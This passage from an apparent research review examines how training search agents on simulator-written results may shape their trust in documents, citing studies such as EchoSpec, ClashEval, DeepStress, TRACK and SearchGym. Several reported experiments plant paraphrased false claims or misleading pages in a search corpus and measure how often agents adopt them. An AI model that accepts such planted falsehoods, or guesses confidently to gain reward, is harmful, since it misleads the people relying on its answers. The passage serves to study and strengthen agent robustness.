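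Some training methods make it easier for false facts to enter the agent's weights. *R-Search* (2025) masks the documents but trains the agent on its own written summaries of the evidence. This is meant to improve how the agent selects and combines facts, but it also puts more of the documents' content into the update. R1-Searcher++, as *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes it, goes further and rewrites retrieved facts as if the agent had recalled them, so that it needs fewer searches later. If a simulator supplied the search results, this method would, by design, store the simulator's claims in the agent's weights.

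The Qwen team's warning therefore applies mainly to agents that train on observations or are taught to memorise what they retrieve. For an agent with ordinary masking, the risk to its stored beliefs looks small, though this is inferred from how the update works, not from a direct test. Researchers could run a simple test by collecting false statements from a simulator's documents, asking the agent about them without search before and after training, and checking whether its answers move towards the simulator's version.

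### Towards memory or towards documents

Most of the direct evidence suggests that outcome reward makes search agents more likely to follow documents. For 1,114 multi-step questions, *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a stored version of Wikipedia, leaving the true source in place. It measured how often an agent that had answered correctly without the copies switched to the false answer. Search-R1 switched 48% of the time with one copy and 66% with eight, four to five percentage points more than the model it was trained from.

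Part of that gap could come from the instructions, because the untrained model was told it could decline to answer and Search-R1's standard prompt doesn't mention this option. But when Yang and colleagues trained the same model themselves and let it decline, it switched 63% to 69% of the time with eight copies, up from 61% before training. They attribute the increase to rewarding the agent for answering from the first passage that states an answer. Search-R1 also stopped searching earlier when the copies were present, by almost the same amount whether the repeated claim was true or false.

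The released ZeroSearch agent followed the false claim more often than the other six trained agents tested, at 53% with one copy of the claim in the corpus and 73% with eight. The others ranged from 33% to 48% with one copy and from 59% to 72% with eight. An agent that had learned to copy would be expected to do this, but the seven agents differ in more than who wrote the documents they trained on. With eight copies, ZeroSearch also found the true source in only 7% of its attempts, so it often had no true source to compare with the false claim. Because the agents had searched before giving their original correct answers, the results don't show how they treat documents that contradict a prior belief.

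Outcome reward also discourages an agent from admitting that it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues removed the true source and found that training cut the share of questions on which the model declined to answer from 47% to between 3% and 14%. *DeepStress* counts expressions of uncertainty separately from wrong answers, but an ordinary outcome reward gives both zero. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer is penalized by λ, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ at zero, any guess that might be right meets this condition. In the worked example, an agent would still do better to copy a disagreeing document that is right 38% of the time than to decline, unless the penalty exceeded about 0.61.

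The most controlled comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning uses puzzles rather than documents. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on games in which a key opens a chest. The key normally works on 80% of tries, but in 5% of games it never works and the player needs another tool. After one failure, the chance that the key is useless is 21%, so the player should try it again. After two failures, the chance is 57%, so the player should switch tools.

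Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as expected from those probabilities, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, they switched 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. Training therefore moved them towards whichever action earned more, even when that meant abandoning the familiar one.

The result changed when the models had rarely seen anyone switch in their original training. When the right switch made up at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it at the standard training length, and the models became even less likely to try it. A run had about an even chance of learning to switch when roughly 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a successful switch. That number is specific to the puzzle and the training method, but a closed loop might entrench a prior in the same way. If the documents seldom correct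 the agent's false beliefs, it will seldom earn reward by giving one up, and may never learn to. This seems unlikely for final answers in ZeroSearch, because the simulator is given the correct ones.

A developer can also reward reliance on memory directly. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) used a reward that protects a model's correct beliefs from misleading documents. On deliberately misleading text, a setting that controls this protection moved most of the way towards memory within eight training steps. That may suit a model with accurate beliefs, but small models often know too little. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that small agents searched less than large ones despite knowing less. Training a small agent to imitate a larger one raised its score on Bamboogle only from 50.6 to 53.2, partly because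 the larger agent often relied on knowledge that the small one lacked. Keeping only examples in which the larger agent looked everything up raised the score to 70.6. These small agents learned by imitation, not from an outcome reward.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) concludes that agents use search to confirm their own guesses. When it removed every document that supported the correct answer, all the agents it tested did worse than they had with no search at all. But the agents often gave up correct answers, which stubborn agents would have kept. They seem to have treated a lack of agreement as evidence against a belief, which is also a way of relying on agreement.

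In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), planting a wrong hypothesis before the search cut accuracy by up to 43.5 points. Hypotheses the agents came up with themselves had smaller and less consistent effects, so some of the drop may have come from deference to the user. Neither study compared the same agents before and after reinforcement learning, so the tendency to seek confirmation may predate that training.

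## How agents handle true sources that surprise them

An agent that searches for confirmation can still reach the right answer if it changes its mind when a good source contradicts it. The fourth claim is that agents trained on simulated results don't revise their beliefs often enough in response to surprising sources, meaning true documents that contradict a belief the agent holds confidently.

Correct news is often surprising in this sense. Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2024, and the model names Rishi Sunak 98 times out of 100 when asked who is prime minister of the United Kingdom. Keir Starmer took over in July 2024. If a user asks the same question that August and the agent finds an article about Starmer's government, it should believe the article, because the article is newer than the training text and prime ministers change every few years.

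The agent might also find a hoax article claiming that Sunak lost office in 2023. This contradicts a correct belief that the agent holds just as confidently. The agent therefore can't use its confidence to decide which article to accept, and has to use other evidence, such as dates, publishers and whether independent sources agree.

### Two error rates

A document that contradicts an agent's prior can lead it into two different mistakes. In a false rejection, the agent keeps a false belief despite a true document. In a false acceptance, it gives up a true belief for a false document. The rates are

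false rejection rate = P(agent keeps its answer | document is right, prior is wrong)

false acceptance rate = P(agent adopts the document's answer | document is wrong, prior is right)

An agent handles sources well only if its rates of false rejection and false acceptance are both low. It could avoid every false rejection without any judgement by believing every document, or every false acceptance by ignoring every document.

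A single accuracy figure hides this trade. The table compares two invented agents on 100 documents that contradict their priors.

| | Credulous agent | Stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 10% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 70% | 10% |
| Correct answers, 50 true and 50 false documents | 60 | 60 |
| Correct answers, 90 true and 10 false documents | 84 | 36 |
| Correct answers, 10 true and 90 false documents | 36 | 84 |

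On an even mix of true and false documents, the two agents score equally well. A test made mostly of false documents would favour the stubborn agent, even though it would be nearly useless for following the news.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both rates for six of the best models at the time. They asked 1,294 questions about real pages on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each model answered first with no document, then with the original page or an altered copy. The alterations multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones.

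Models of that generation were far more likely to accept a false answer from a document than to reject a true one. They kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time when only the document was right, and adopted the document's false answer 31% to 63% of the time when only the model was right.

Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that compares a model's confidence in its answer with and without the document, and keeps the answer whose confidence ranks higher among answers produced the same way. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It accepted false documents less often (about 21% of the time, down from about 61%) but rejected true ones more often (about 17%, up from about 4%). The published error rates are half of these because they divide each kind of error by all the cases, and the benchmark gives true and false documents equal weight. If the correction left GPT-4o's other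 errors unchanged, it would lower accuracy wherever more than about three quarters of the contradicting documents were true.

Models resisted documents more when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues plotted how often a model followed the document against the probability it had assigned to its own answer, and the slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, a model that was 90% sure followed the document 18 percentage points less often than one that was 50% sure. The slope is not a fault in itself, because a sensible reader would also resist more when more confident. Because of the slope, though, an average over all questions understates how strongly a model resists when it is most confident. Each question had only one true document and up to ten altered ones, so the slopes mostly describe resistance to false documents.

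The models also followed documents less often when the altered value was further from the truth. In one example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum dose of a drug was 20 mg, when the correct dose was 30 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3 or 300 mg. An implausible value is a useful warning sign for drug doses, but the same test would count against a true report of something unprecedented.

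Starmer's appointment is harder for the model than the questions about recent news because it has a confident answer that used to be true. A model that has never learned how many points a basketball player scored in a particular game has no firm belief to give up. Without a document, GPT-4o got 9% of the news questions right and gave its answers an average probability of 0.47, compared with 0.82 for drug doses. With the correct article, it got 97% of the news questions right.

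### Search agents with bad documents

*DeepStress*, published in July 2026, tests search agents under much worse conditions than they normally face. Its software intercepts each search and returns one document, which another model, Gemma-4-31B, writes to fit the query. The experimenters control whether the source looks credible from its address and style (trustworthiness), whether the document addresses the query (relevance), and whether its claims are true (factuality).

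The experimenters tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose difficult questions usually require many searches. Six of the systems were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other six were smaller open agents, including Search-R1 and two versions of DR-Tulu. Each system attempted every question under seven conditions. In one, every document was trustworthy, relevant and factual. In each of the other six, half or all of the documents lacked one of these properties. This produced 33,600 attempts, each limited to 100 searches.

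The false documents were obviously false. One describes Claude Debussy as a seventeenth-century composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. The true documents drew on evidence from the datasets, but human annotators judged 13 of the 69 they checked not factual, which suggests that even a simulator with good evidence makes some errors.

The table shows results for four of the systems, with both datasets combined.

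| System | Correct with good documents | Correct with only false documents | Wrong answer with only false documents | Declined or ran out of searches with only false documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (medium) | 81% | 31% | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 63% | 24% | 8% | 68% |
| Search-R1 | 80% | 11% | 90% | 0% |
| DR-Tulu | 60% | 11% | 59% | 3% |

DR-Tulu's remaining attempts ended without a properly marked answer. Search-R1 never declined to answer, and nearly always gave a wrong one.

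The combined figures don't show how much results differed between the datasets. Given only false documents, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, close to the 66% it scored without search. On BrowseComp-Plus, scores fell almost to zero, because models can rarely answer those questions from memory.

GPT-5-mini therefore kept most of its correct answers when given false documents, with a net loss of about a twelfth at medium effort. Search-R1 had a net loss of at least a third: it got 32% of the HotpotQA questions right without searching and at most 21% with false documents.

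Search-R1 also barely reacted to signs of low credibility. It got 80% of questions right when every source looked reputable, and 79% when every document read like sensational junk and carried the address of a site known for misleading content. A judge model found almost no concern about document quality in samples of Search-R1's reasoning.

However, the junk documents were still true, so ignoring the warning signs did not harm Search-R1. GPT-5-mini at high effort was more cautious and fell from 63% to 33%, mainly because it kept searching for something better until it reached the limit. *DeepStress* gives agents credit for declining to answer in this condition, which is reasonable when nobody has told them that the documents are true. But as a test of false rejection, the condition favours Search-R1.

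When half of the documents were false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 68% of questions right and Search-R1 got 51%. An agent could find the truth by searching repeatedly, because the true documents agreed with one another while the false ones contained unrelated errors. This strategy would fail if a simulator kept repeating the same error.

*DeepStress* attributes the weakness of the smaller agents to narrow training rewards, but they also differ from GPT-5-mini in size and in much else.

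These results don't settle the fourth claim, for two reasons. First, the test used false documents that contradict true beliefs, so it measures something close to false acceptance. It didn't test whether agents accept true documents that contradict false beliefs. GPT-5-mini could have scored 60% on HotpotQA through good judgement, or through a tendency to reject documents that contradict its beliefs, which would also make it reject the article about Starmer. Second, the 12 systems did not include ZeroSearch, so the results don't compare agents trained on simulated documents with agents trained on real ones.

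### True documents that contradict a false belief

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Starmer example. One part of its benchmark, TRACK, has 500 multi-step questions based on facts as of September 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. A typical question is where the prime minister's spouse was born. A model that still treats Sunak as prime minister will recall the wrong spouse.

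Feng and colleagues asked each model ten times about every fact needed to answer a question. They counted a fact as unknown if the model's most common answer was not the correct one. They then added correct statements of the unknown facts to the prompt with the question. The table shows how often four of the models reached the right final answer.

| Model | From its own knowledge | With the unknown facts supplied |
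|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17% | 91% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 27% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 94% |

Three of these models used the new facts readily, while Llama hardly benefited. Size can't explain this, because the smallest Qwen model has less than a sixth as many parameters as Llama. When Feng and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the answers, only 13% of Llama's attempts were consistent with all the necessary facts. Some of its correct answers may have been luck, since a former officeholder can share a birthplace with the current one.

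Longer reasoning did not reliably help. When Qwen-3 1.7B reasoned at length, its accuracy when given the facts fell from 91% to 51%, and the 4B version's fell from 94% to 63%. The 8B version improved slightly.

Irrelevant facts also caused errors. Feng and colleagues combined the updates for all 500 questions into one pool, so a model had to pick out the ones it needed. Qwen-3 1.7B then got both the reasoning and the answer right in 22% of attempts, down from 84%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 71%. A search agent faces a similar problem, because most of what it retrieves is irrelevant to the belief it needs to revise.

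TRACK does not distinguish outdated beliefs from missing ones. Feng and colleagues measure a model's confidence by how often it gives the correct answer, so a model that wrongly names Sunak all ten times gets the same score as one that makes ten different wrong guesses. They also supply only true facts, so a model that believed everything in its prompt would score perfectly. The test therefore measures only whether models reject true information.

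Pagadala and colleagues took 709 BrowseComp-Plus questions that at least one of four open models had answered wrongly. They put each model's own wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages containing the right answer. The models could not search in this part of the study.

When the wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier reply, three of the models repeated it only 0.6% to 3% of the time. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Nano, repeated it 27.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 57%, from 73% when there was no earlier answer. When a user insisted that the wrong answer was right, Nemotron repeated it 49% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also lost accuracy when the user insisted, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

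Most of these models therefore had low false rejection rates once they had the right passage. But the confidence came from the wording of the conversation, and few models can answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, so many of the original errors were probably guesses. A belief learned from thousands of documents might be harder to change.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a model's knowledge can compete with what it reads. The experimenters reversed research data to support the opposite conclusion, then had agents analyse them. On tasks about genes, the agents followed the reversed data in 58% of runs. When the experimenters replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, the figure rose to 93%. Hiding the names barely affected how well the agents analysed the original data, so the difference probably came from what the agents remembered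 about the genes. Their memories were correct in this case and the data were artificial, but an agent that resisted a genuine discovery in the same way would falsely reject it.

Search results on the real web often disagree because some pages are out of date. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected search results, mostly from Google, for 458 queries and had trained annotators classify the conflicts among them. Outdated information caused the conflict for 62 queries, and misinformation for only five. The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches. But they argue that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top ten results. If so, wrongly rejecting true sources matters more in everyday searches than a test full of invented falsehoods would suggest.

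Outdated pages are especially risky for an agent that trusts sources for agreeing with its prior. In the Starmer example, a 2023 article that calls Sunak the prime minister matches the agent's prior, and the newer article contradicts it. The agent would trust the wrong article unless it went by the publication dates instead.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model that Cattan and colleagues tested, responded appropriately in 74% of cases involving outdated information or misinformation. This rose only to 80% when it was told which type of conflict it faced. Models often hedged by listing several possible answers when one was clearly current. The study did not record what the models believed before they read the results, so it can't show whether they did worse when the newer source surprised them.

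Recent models still often accept false claims from documents. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could reliably answer. They then added a document that argued for a wrong answer. The models mostly adopted the wrong answer, except on one older benchmark whose documents contradict obvious facts. Only about a third of their responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models often noted it in their reasoning but not in their replies.

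In these studies, language models more often trust sources too readily than reject true ones, with exceptions such as Nemotron and Llama-3.2. Training on simulated search results would have to change an agent's behavior considerably to make rejecting true sources its main problem.

### Sources the agent never reads

In most of these tests, the experimenters gave the model the important document. A search agent can also miss a surprising source by never finding or opening it.

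In the experiment by Yang and colleagues with repeated false claims, agents usually did not follow the false claim when they had retrieved the original true source. With eight copies of the false claim in the corpus, they followed it in 25% to 34% of attempts that retrieved the true source and in 70% to 85% of attempts that did not. The copies misled agents mainly by filling the top results. As the number of copies rose from one to eight, the share of attempts that retrieved the true source fell from 53–72% to 20–31%, depending on the agent.

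Pagadala and colleagues placed a wrong answer in the conversation and gave two agents 20 results per search instead of five. The agents retrieved 8.6 percentage points more of the pages containing the correct answer, but they opened such pages no more often, and accuracy rose by only about half a point.

Putting the decisive passage straight into the prompt worked much better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron still kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer.

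An agent can therefore mishandle surprising sources in ways that its false rejection rate doesn't measure. ZeroSearch gives agents no practice in choosing which page to open, because they read every result in full. The same is true of Search-R1, so this limitation isn't specific to simulation.

### ZeroSearch on real Google results

Sun and colleagues trained their agents on simulated results but tested them with real Google searches. They compared these agents with versions of Search-R1 that they trained on Google. The table gives exact-match accuracy for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B.

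| Test set | ZeroSearch | Search-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.4 | 43.4 | −1.0 |
| TriviaQA | 66.4 | 61.4 | +5.0 |
| PopQA | 60.4 | 54.6 | +5.8 |
| HotpotQA | 32.0 | 31.2 | +0.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.0 | 37.2 | −3.2 |
| MuSiQue | 18.0 | 18.2 | −0.2 |
| Bamboogle | 33.3 | 30.6 | +2.8 |
| Average | 40.93 | 39.51 | +1.42 |

ZeroSearch did better on four test sets and worse on three. Its lead comes almost entirely from TriviaQA and PopQA, where a question usually needs only one fact. Apart from Natural Questions, the other sets require an agent to combine several facts, and both agents average 29.3 on them. ZeroSearch's simulator isn't given the intermediate facts, so if the loop were harmful, its agent might have scored lower than the other agent on these questions. It did not, but the two agents could still have reached their answers in different ways.

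The 1.4-point lead is small enough to be chance. The scores are consistent with a sample of 500 questions from each test set except Bamboogle, where they are consistent with 72, so ZeroSearch's lead on Bamboogle would be two questions. But agents trained on simulated search also led in the other five pairings of models that Sun and colleagues tried, so simulated search is unlikely to be much worse overall.

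They also varied the simulator while keeping the agent, Qwen2.5-3B, the same. Before any reinforcement learning, this agent averaged 8.8%.

| Simulator size | Simulator with instructions only | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| 7 billion | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| 14 billion | 31.5% | 34.5% |

Training on Google gave 32.8%, slightly less than training on either of the two larger fine-tuned simulators. Larger simulators may have helped because they made fewer factual errors, which would fit the worry about inherited beliefs. Sun and colleagues suggest that larger simulators are also better at keeping useful and noisy documents apart, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

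ZeroSearch both replaces Google's documents and adds a noise schedule, so comparing it with Google doesn't isolate the effect of either change. When Sun and colleagues dropped the schedule and made half the results noisy throughout, the Qwen agent averaged 32.6%, about the same as with Google. An agent based on Llama-3.2-3B averaged 34.8%, compared with 34.2% with Google. The schedule may therefore account for much of ZeroSearch's lead, though the runs without it probably contained more noise overall.

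Equal averages are good evidence against a large, general harm. Suppose that on 150 of 500 questions, a real search returns a correct answer that the agent didn't already have. If simulated training made the agent reject an extra fifth of those answers, it would answer 30 fewer questions correctly, a drop of six percentage points. A drop that large would be hard to miss across six pairings.

A harm confined to surprising sources could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the agent holds a confident false belief on 40 of the 500 questions, and the search returns a document with the correct answer for 15 of them. If the agent rejected an extra fifth of those documents, it would get three more questions wrong and its score would drop by 0.6 points. That drop is smaller than the ordinary differences between test sets in the table.

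The seven test sets also predate the models, so they contain no questions about events after training. *SSRL* includes tests with real search, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares simulated and live training, but both share the main limitation that overall scores do not separate questions by what the agent believed beforehand.

Tests by Yang and colleagues provide the little evidence there is on how ZeroSearch handles contradictions. They suggest that it accepts what documents say too readily, which is the opposite of what the fourth claim predicts. But an agent can accept most documents too readily and still resist those that contradict its firmest beliefs.

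### The missing experiment

A researcher could test the fourth claim by training copies of one model that differ only in the source of their search results. One group would train on real documents, another with a ZeroSearch simulator given the reference answers, and a third with a simulator not given them. The third group is needed because the reference answers keep ZeroSearch's loop partly open. All three groups would need the same questions, reward, number of steps and share of uninformative results. Each group would also need several runs, because reinforcement learning produces a slightly different agent each time.

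After training, the researcher would ask every agent each test question 100 times without search. Training can change an agent's beliefs, so a fair comparison would use questions on which all the agents hold the same false belief with similar confidence. The researcher could group these questions by how often the agents give the false answer, for example less than 30% of the time, 30% to 70%, and more than 70%.

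Each agent would then read a true, human-written document that contradicts its belief. Some of these documents should show their dates and report events from after the model's training. On questions the agents answer correctly without search, they would instead read a false document of the same length and style. The tests would measure how often agents reject true documents and accept false ones at each level of confidence. Researchers should also test the starting model to see which tendencies it had before it learned to search.

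| Simulated training compared with real training | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| More false rejections, fewer false acceptances | The agent gives its own beliefs more weight against all documents |
| More false rejections, as many or more false acceptances | The agent is worse at telling true documents from false ones |
| Fewer false rejections, more false acceptances | The agent is more credulous |
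| No difference in either rate | Who wrote the training documents had no measurable effect |

The fourth claim predicts one of the first two results. It also predicts that the gap in false rejections will widen as the agents become more confident. If the gap were the same at every level of confidence, that would suggest a general distrust of documents, perhaps because real pages look unfamiliar to an agent that has read only simulated ones.

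The experiment would need only about 300 questions for each group at each level of confidence to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 20% to 30%. Finding that many strong false beliefs would take some work, but models as small as Qwen2.5-7B make plenty of errors, and recent changes in officeholders, records and prices would supply more.

A second round should let the agents search for themselves, because an agent might judge surprising documents fairly when a tester provides them but stop searching too soon to find them.

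## Training environments that supply facts from outside the simulator

Developers can open the loop without waiting for the results of such an experiment. Several already train search agents on facts from a database or stored web pages, so the agent depends less on what a simulator learned in its own training. Different environments prevent different parts of the problem. Some also create a new one, because their documents are so reliable that the agent never learns when to doubt them.

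### Worlds made of invented facts

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes how the Qwen team trained its search agents in 1,000 fictional worlds. A group of language-model agents built each world by collecting real documents on a subject, designing a database to suit it and filling the database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One world has a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but made-up model numbers. The answer to each training question came from a database query, so it did not depend on a model's recall. A model then wrote a question to fit the answer.

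During training, the simulator receives a short description of a fictional world and writes every search result and page to match. If the description says that 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, the simulator writes population records and news reports that fit. It also invents details that the description doesn't include. Many such details would be false in an imitation of the real web, but in a fictional world they can't contradict outside facts unless they involve something real, such as a phone brand.

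The team also told the simulator to write search snippets that "tease information without fully answering". Each page of results mixes highly relevant items with background material. To get a complete answer, the agent has to open pages with a second tool and combine what it finds.

The team then tested the agents on the real web with WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that each ask for a table of facts. A 35-billion-parameter model's score for individual cells, which penalises both wrong and missing entries, rose from 34.02 to 50.31, and its score for complete rows rose from 13.72 to 24.21. A 397-billion-parameter model improved less, with its cell score rising from 70.11 to 73.98. Training on invented pages can therefore improve how well an agent searches real ones. LiteResearcher, another 2026 project that *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites, also trained search agents in virtual worlds and found that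 their skills transferred.

When the team trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with a live search engine, it scored 45.6 on cells, compared with 50.3 when trained in the fictional worlds. Training in the fictional worlds raised the number of pages the agent opened per attempt from about 2.5 to four, while training with live search lowered it to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information to answer. A WideSearch task needs many facts, so opening more pages could account for the fictional-world agent's whole lead.

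The training questions must have differed too, since a live search engine can't answer questions about a fictional phone market. The comparison also covers only the first 60 training steps. A fairer test would shorten the live engine's snippets so that both agents had to open pages. The team could also have tried fictional worlds with full answers in the snippets, but it withheld them from the start.

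### Training without a prior

The first two claims hardly apply to fictional worlds. The simulator's beliefs about the real world have little effect on the answers, and the simulator can't share the agent's mistake about a fact that is new to both.

These environments also give the agent no reason to rely on agreement between a document and its prior answer, because it has no prior answer and would never find a match. An agent does well if it believes what it reads and scores close to zero if it answers from memory.

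The agent may still have expectations, for example about which brand leads the phone market. The model that filled the database may well have shared them, especially since the team checked that the invented facts followed realistic patterns. But when every document is meant to be true, a match with these expectations doesn't make one more credible than another.

An agent trained in a fictional world gets no practice in weighing a document against what it already believes. A defender of fictional worlds could reply that the agent needs little such practice, because one that has learned to rely on its sources will accept a true article about Keir Starmer's government even if its weights still encode Rishi Sunak as prime minister. Small agents often guess when they should search, and training in a world they know nothing about is a good way to correct this habit.

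However, the same habit would lead the agent to accept the hoax article about Sunak's fall in 2023. In most tests with contradicting documents, language models already accept false documents more often than they reject true ones, and training in an environment where every document is right probably makes this worse. ZeroSearch has a similar weakness because its useful documents nearly always contain the correct final answer. Fictional worlds address the third claim well, but they may make an agent worse at judging sources.

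A developer could fix part of this by putting disagreements into the fictional world. For example, one page might be out of date, and three others might have copied its error. The developer knows which page is right, so the reward can favour agents that work it out from the dates and the copying. The developer could also include deliberately misleading documents. This would teach an agent to choose between documents, which is a different skill from choosing between a document and its own confident belief.

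Worlds set in the future come closest to teaching that skill. A phone ranking from 2029 may contradict what the agent knows about today's market, and the date explains why. The agent is then rewarded for accepting a newer source over an older belief, which is what it should do in the Starmer example. But the training would also need some questions where the surprising page is wrong, or the agent would learn only to believe whichever page has the latest date.

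### A fictional encyclopedia with checked links

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, built one large fictional world and generated all its documents in advance. They started from a knowledge graph, a network of entities, such as people and cities, linked by their relations. Rules kept the graph consistent, so that a city lies in only one country and a marriage links both spouses. A program filled the graph with about 3,600 invented entities. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style page for each one, based on its attributes and links.

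Zhang and colleagues checked every link by running 15 search queries for it against the finished pages. They kept the link only if at least five of the queries returned the page it leads to. In symbols, a link from u to v stays in the graph if

|{q : page v is among the top results for q}| ≥ 5

where q ranges over the 15 queries. Training questions follow chains of up to 12 such links, so an agent can always find the evidence it needs. But the check doesn't compare the text of a page with the graph. If the writing model misstated a fact, the link would survive as long as searches still found the page.

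Zhang and colleagues call their environment "closed-loop" because its questions, answers and documents all come from the same graph. This design differs from a closed epistemic loop and in one way prevents one. A search agent learns to over-rely on agreement if the stored answers contain its own errors, but answers taken from an invented graph can't repeat the agent's false beliefs about the real world.

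They built it because they consider stored Wikipedia text a poor match for older question sets. Some questions are ambiguous, and some stored answers conflict with the text the agent searches. An agent can then lose reward for sound reasoning, or earn it for an invented answer that happens to match. They blame such mismatches for the collapse of a Search-R1 training run after about 160 steps. They also object that models have already seen most of Wikipedia, so an agent can sometimes answer without searching.

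Their main comparison uses agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. All of them searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia during testing, and another language model graded the answers. The averages below are split between three test sets whose questions mostly need one fact and four whose questions need several.

| Agent | Documents in training | One fact | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Written by a simulator | 48.3% | 33.6% |
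| Search-R1, GRPO version | Wikipedia | 48.9% | 32.7% |
| Search-R1, PPO version | Wikipedia | 56.4% | 49.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, local version | Wikipedia | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, web version | Live web | 56.0% | 53.6% |
| SearchGym | Written from an invented graph | 56.6% | 60.0% |

SearchGym beats ZeroSearch by 8 points on single-fact questions and by 26 on questions that combine several facts. One would expect this pattern if ZeroSearch's agents suffered from unreliable intermediate facts, which its simulator has to recall from its weights. But the GRPO version of Search-R1 trained on human-written text and did no better than ZeroSearch. The PPO version, trained on the same kind of documents, did 17 points better on the questions that combine facts. Other parts of the training evidently matter a great deal, so the table can't isolate the effect of where the facts came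 from.

SearchGym training also transferred to the live web. On 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a collection of difficult research tasks, the SearchGym agent answered 42.7% correctly in at least one of four attempts and Gao and colleagues' web-trained agent answered 38.8%, a difference of four questions. On xbench-DeepSearch, another hard set, the scores were 49% and 32%. But the starting model had a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the average over the seven test sets in the table was 46.5% instead of 58.6%.

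Part of SearchGym's advantage may come from teaching the agent to choose what to read. A search returns only snippets, and the agent must decide which pages to open. On the live web, the SearchGym-trained agent opened 0.90 pages per question, compared with 0.07 for the web-trained agent. When Zhang and colleagues made the search tool return full documents automatically, the GAIA score fell from 42.7% to 35.9%, and the average on questions that combine several facts fell from 60.0% to 52.3%. Agents often find a surprising source and then fail to open it, so practice in choosing pages could help with the fourth claim even though none of SearchGym's documents contradicts a real-world belief.

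The agent may not stay ignorant of the fictional world for long, because it could start to remember invented facts that it keeps restating in its reasoning. SearchGym has more than 41,000 questions about 3,600 entities, or about 11 per entity, and training goes through them five times. ZeroSearch's agents see most questions no more than once. Remembering the invented facts would be harmless outside the fictional world as long as no invented person shares a name with a real one, but inside it the agent would slowly acquire a prior about the answers.

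Memorisation also complicates SearchGym's own test, which consists of 642 held-out questions about the same entities used in training. Qwen3-8B answered 17.6% of the simpler questions correctly before training and 75.0% afterwards, but some of that gain could be memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 had not trained on SearchGym's world, so its score of 69.4% is a cleaner measure of search ability. Testing the trained agent on the same questions without a search tool would show how much it had memorised.

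Memorisation could be useful. A researcher could train an agent on the fictional encyclopedia until it answered confidently from memory, then change some of the facts and test whether its answers followed the revised pages. The researcher would know which beliefs the agent had learned, how it had learned them and which were now false. Real-world beliefs are much harder to control, though beliefs learned in a few thousand training steps might be easier to dislodge than those from a model's original training.

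### Real web pages in a "simulated" environment

Ai2 released DR Tulu 2 in December 2026. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes an agent with four billion parameters that trained entirely in "simulated search environments", but only the search engine is simulated. DR-Anything, the software that builds these environments, collects real web pages ahead of time and serves them from Ai2's own computers. The agent therefore trained on a frozen corpus, and its success provides little evidence about training on documents that a language model makes up.

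DR-Anything starts with a collection of documents and some seeds, which can be names, facts or documents that users have clicked on. It uses these to produce a local search environment, training questions and criteria for grading the answers. Developers can choose the collection, so an agent can practise on financial or scientific documents instead of general web pages. In Ai2's experiments, training on as few as 100 questions improved an agent on a new kind of research task.

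Storing the pages reduced Ai2's search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. Techkoll's *Ai2:s sökagent tränades i simulerad miljö och slår större öppna agenter* (2026), which relays a report from the technology site The Decoder, describes $17.52 as the cost of building the environment and $4,548 as the price of sending the same queries, just over nine million, to a search service. The two descriptions of the $17.52, as search fees and as the cost of building the environment, are consistent if it paid for the searches that gathered the pages.

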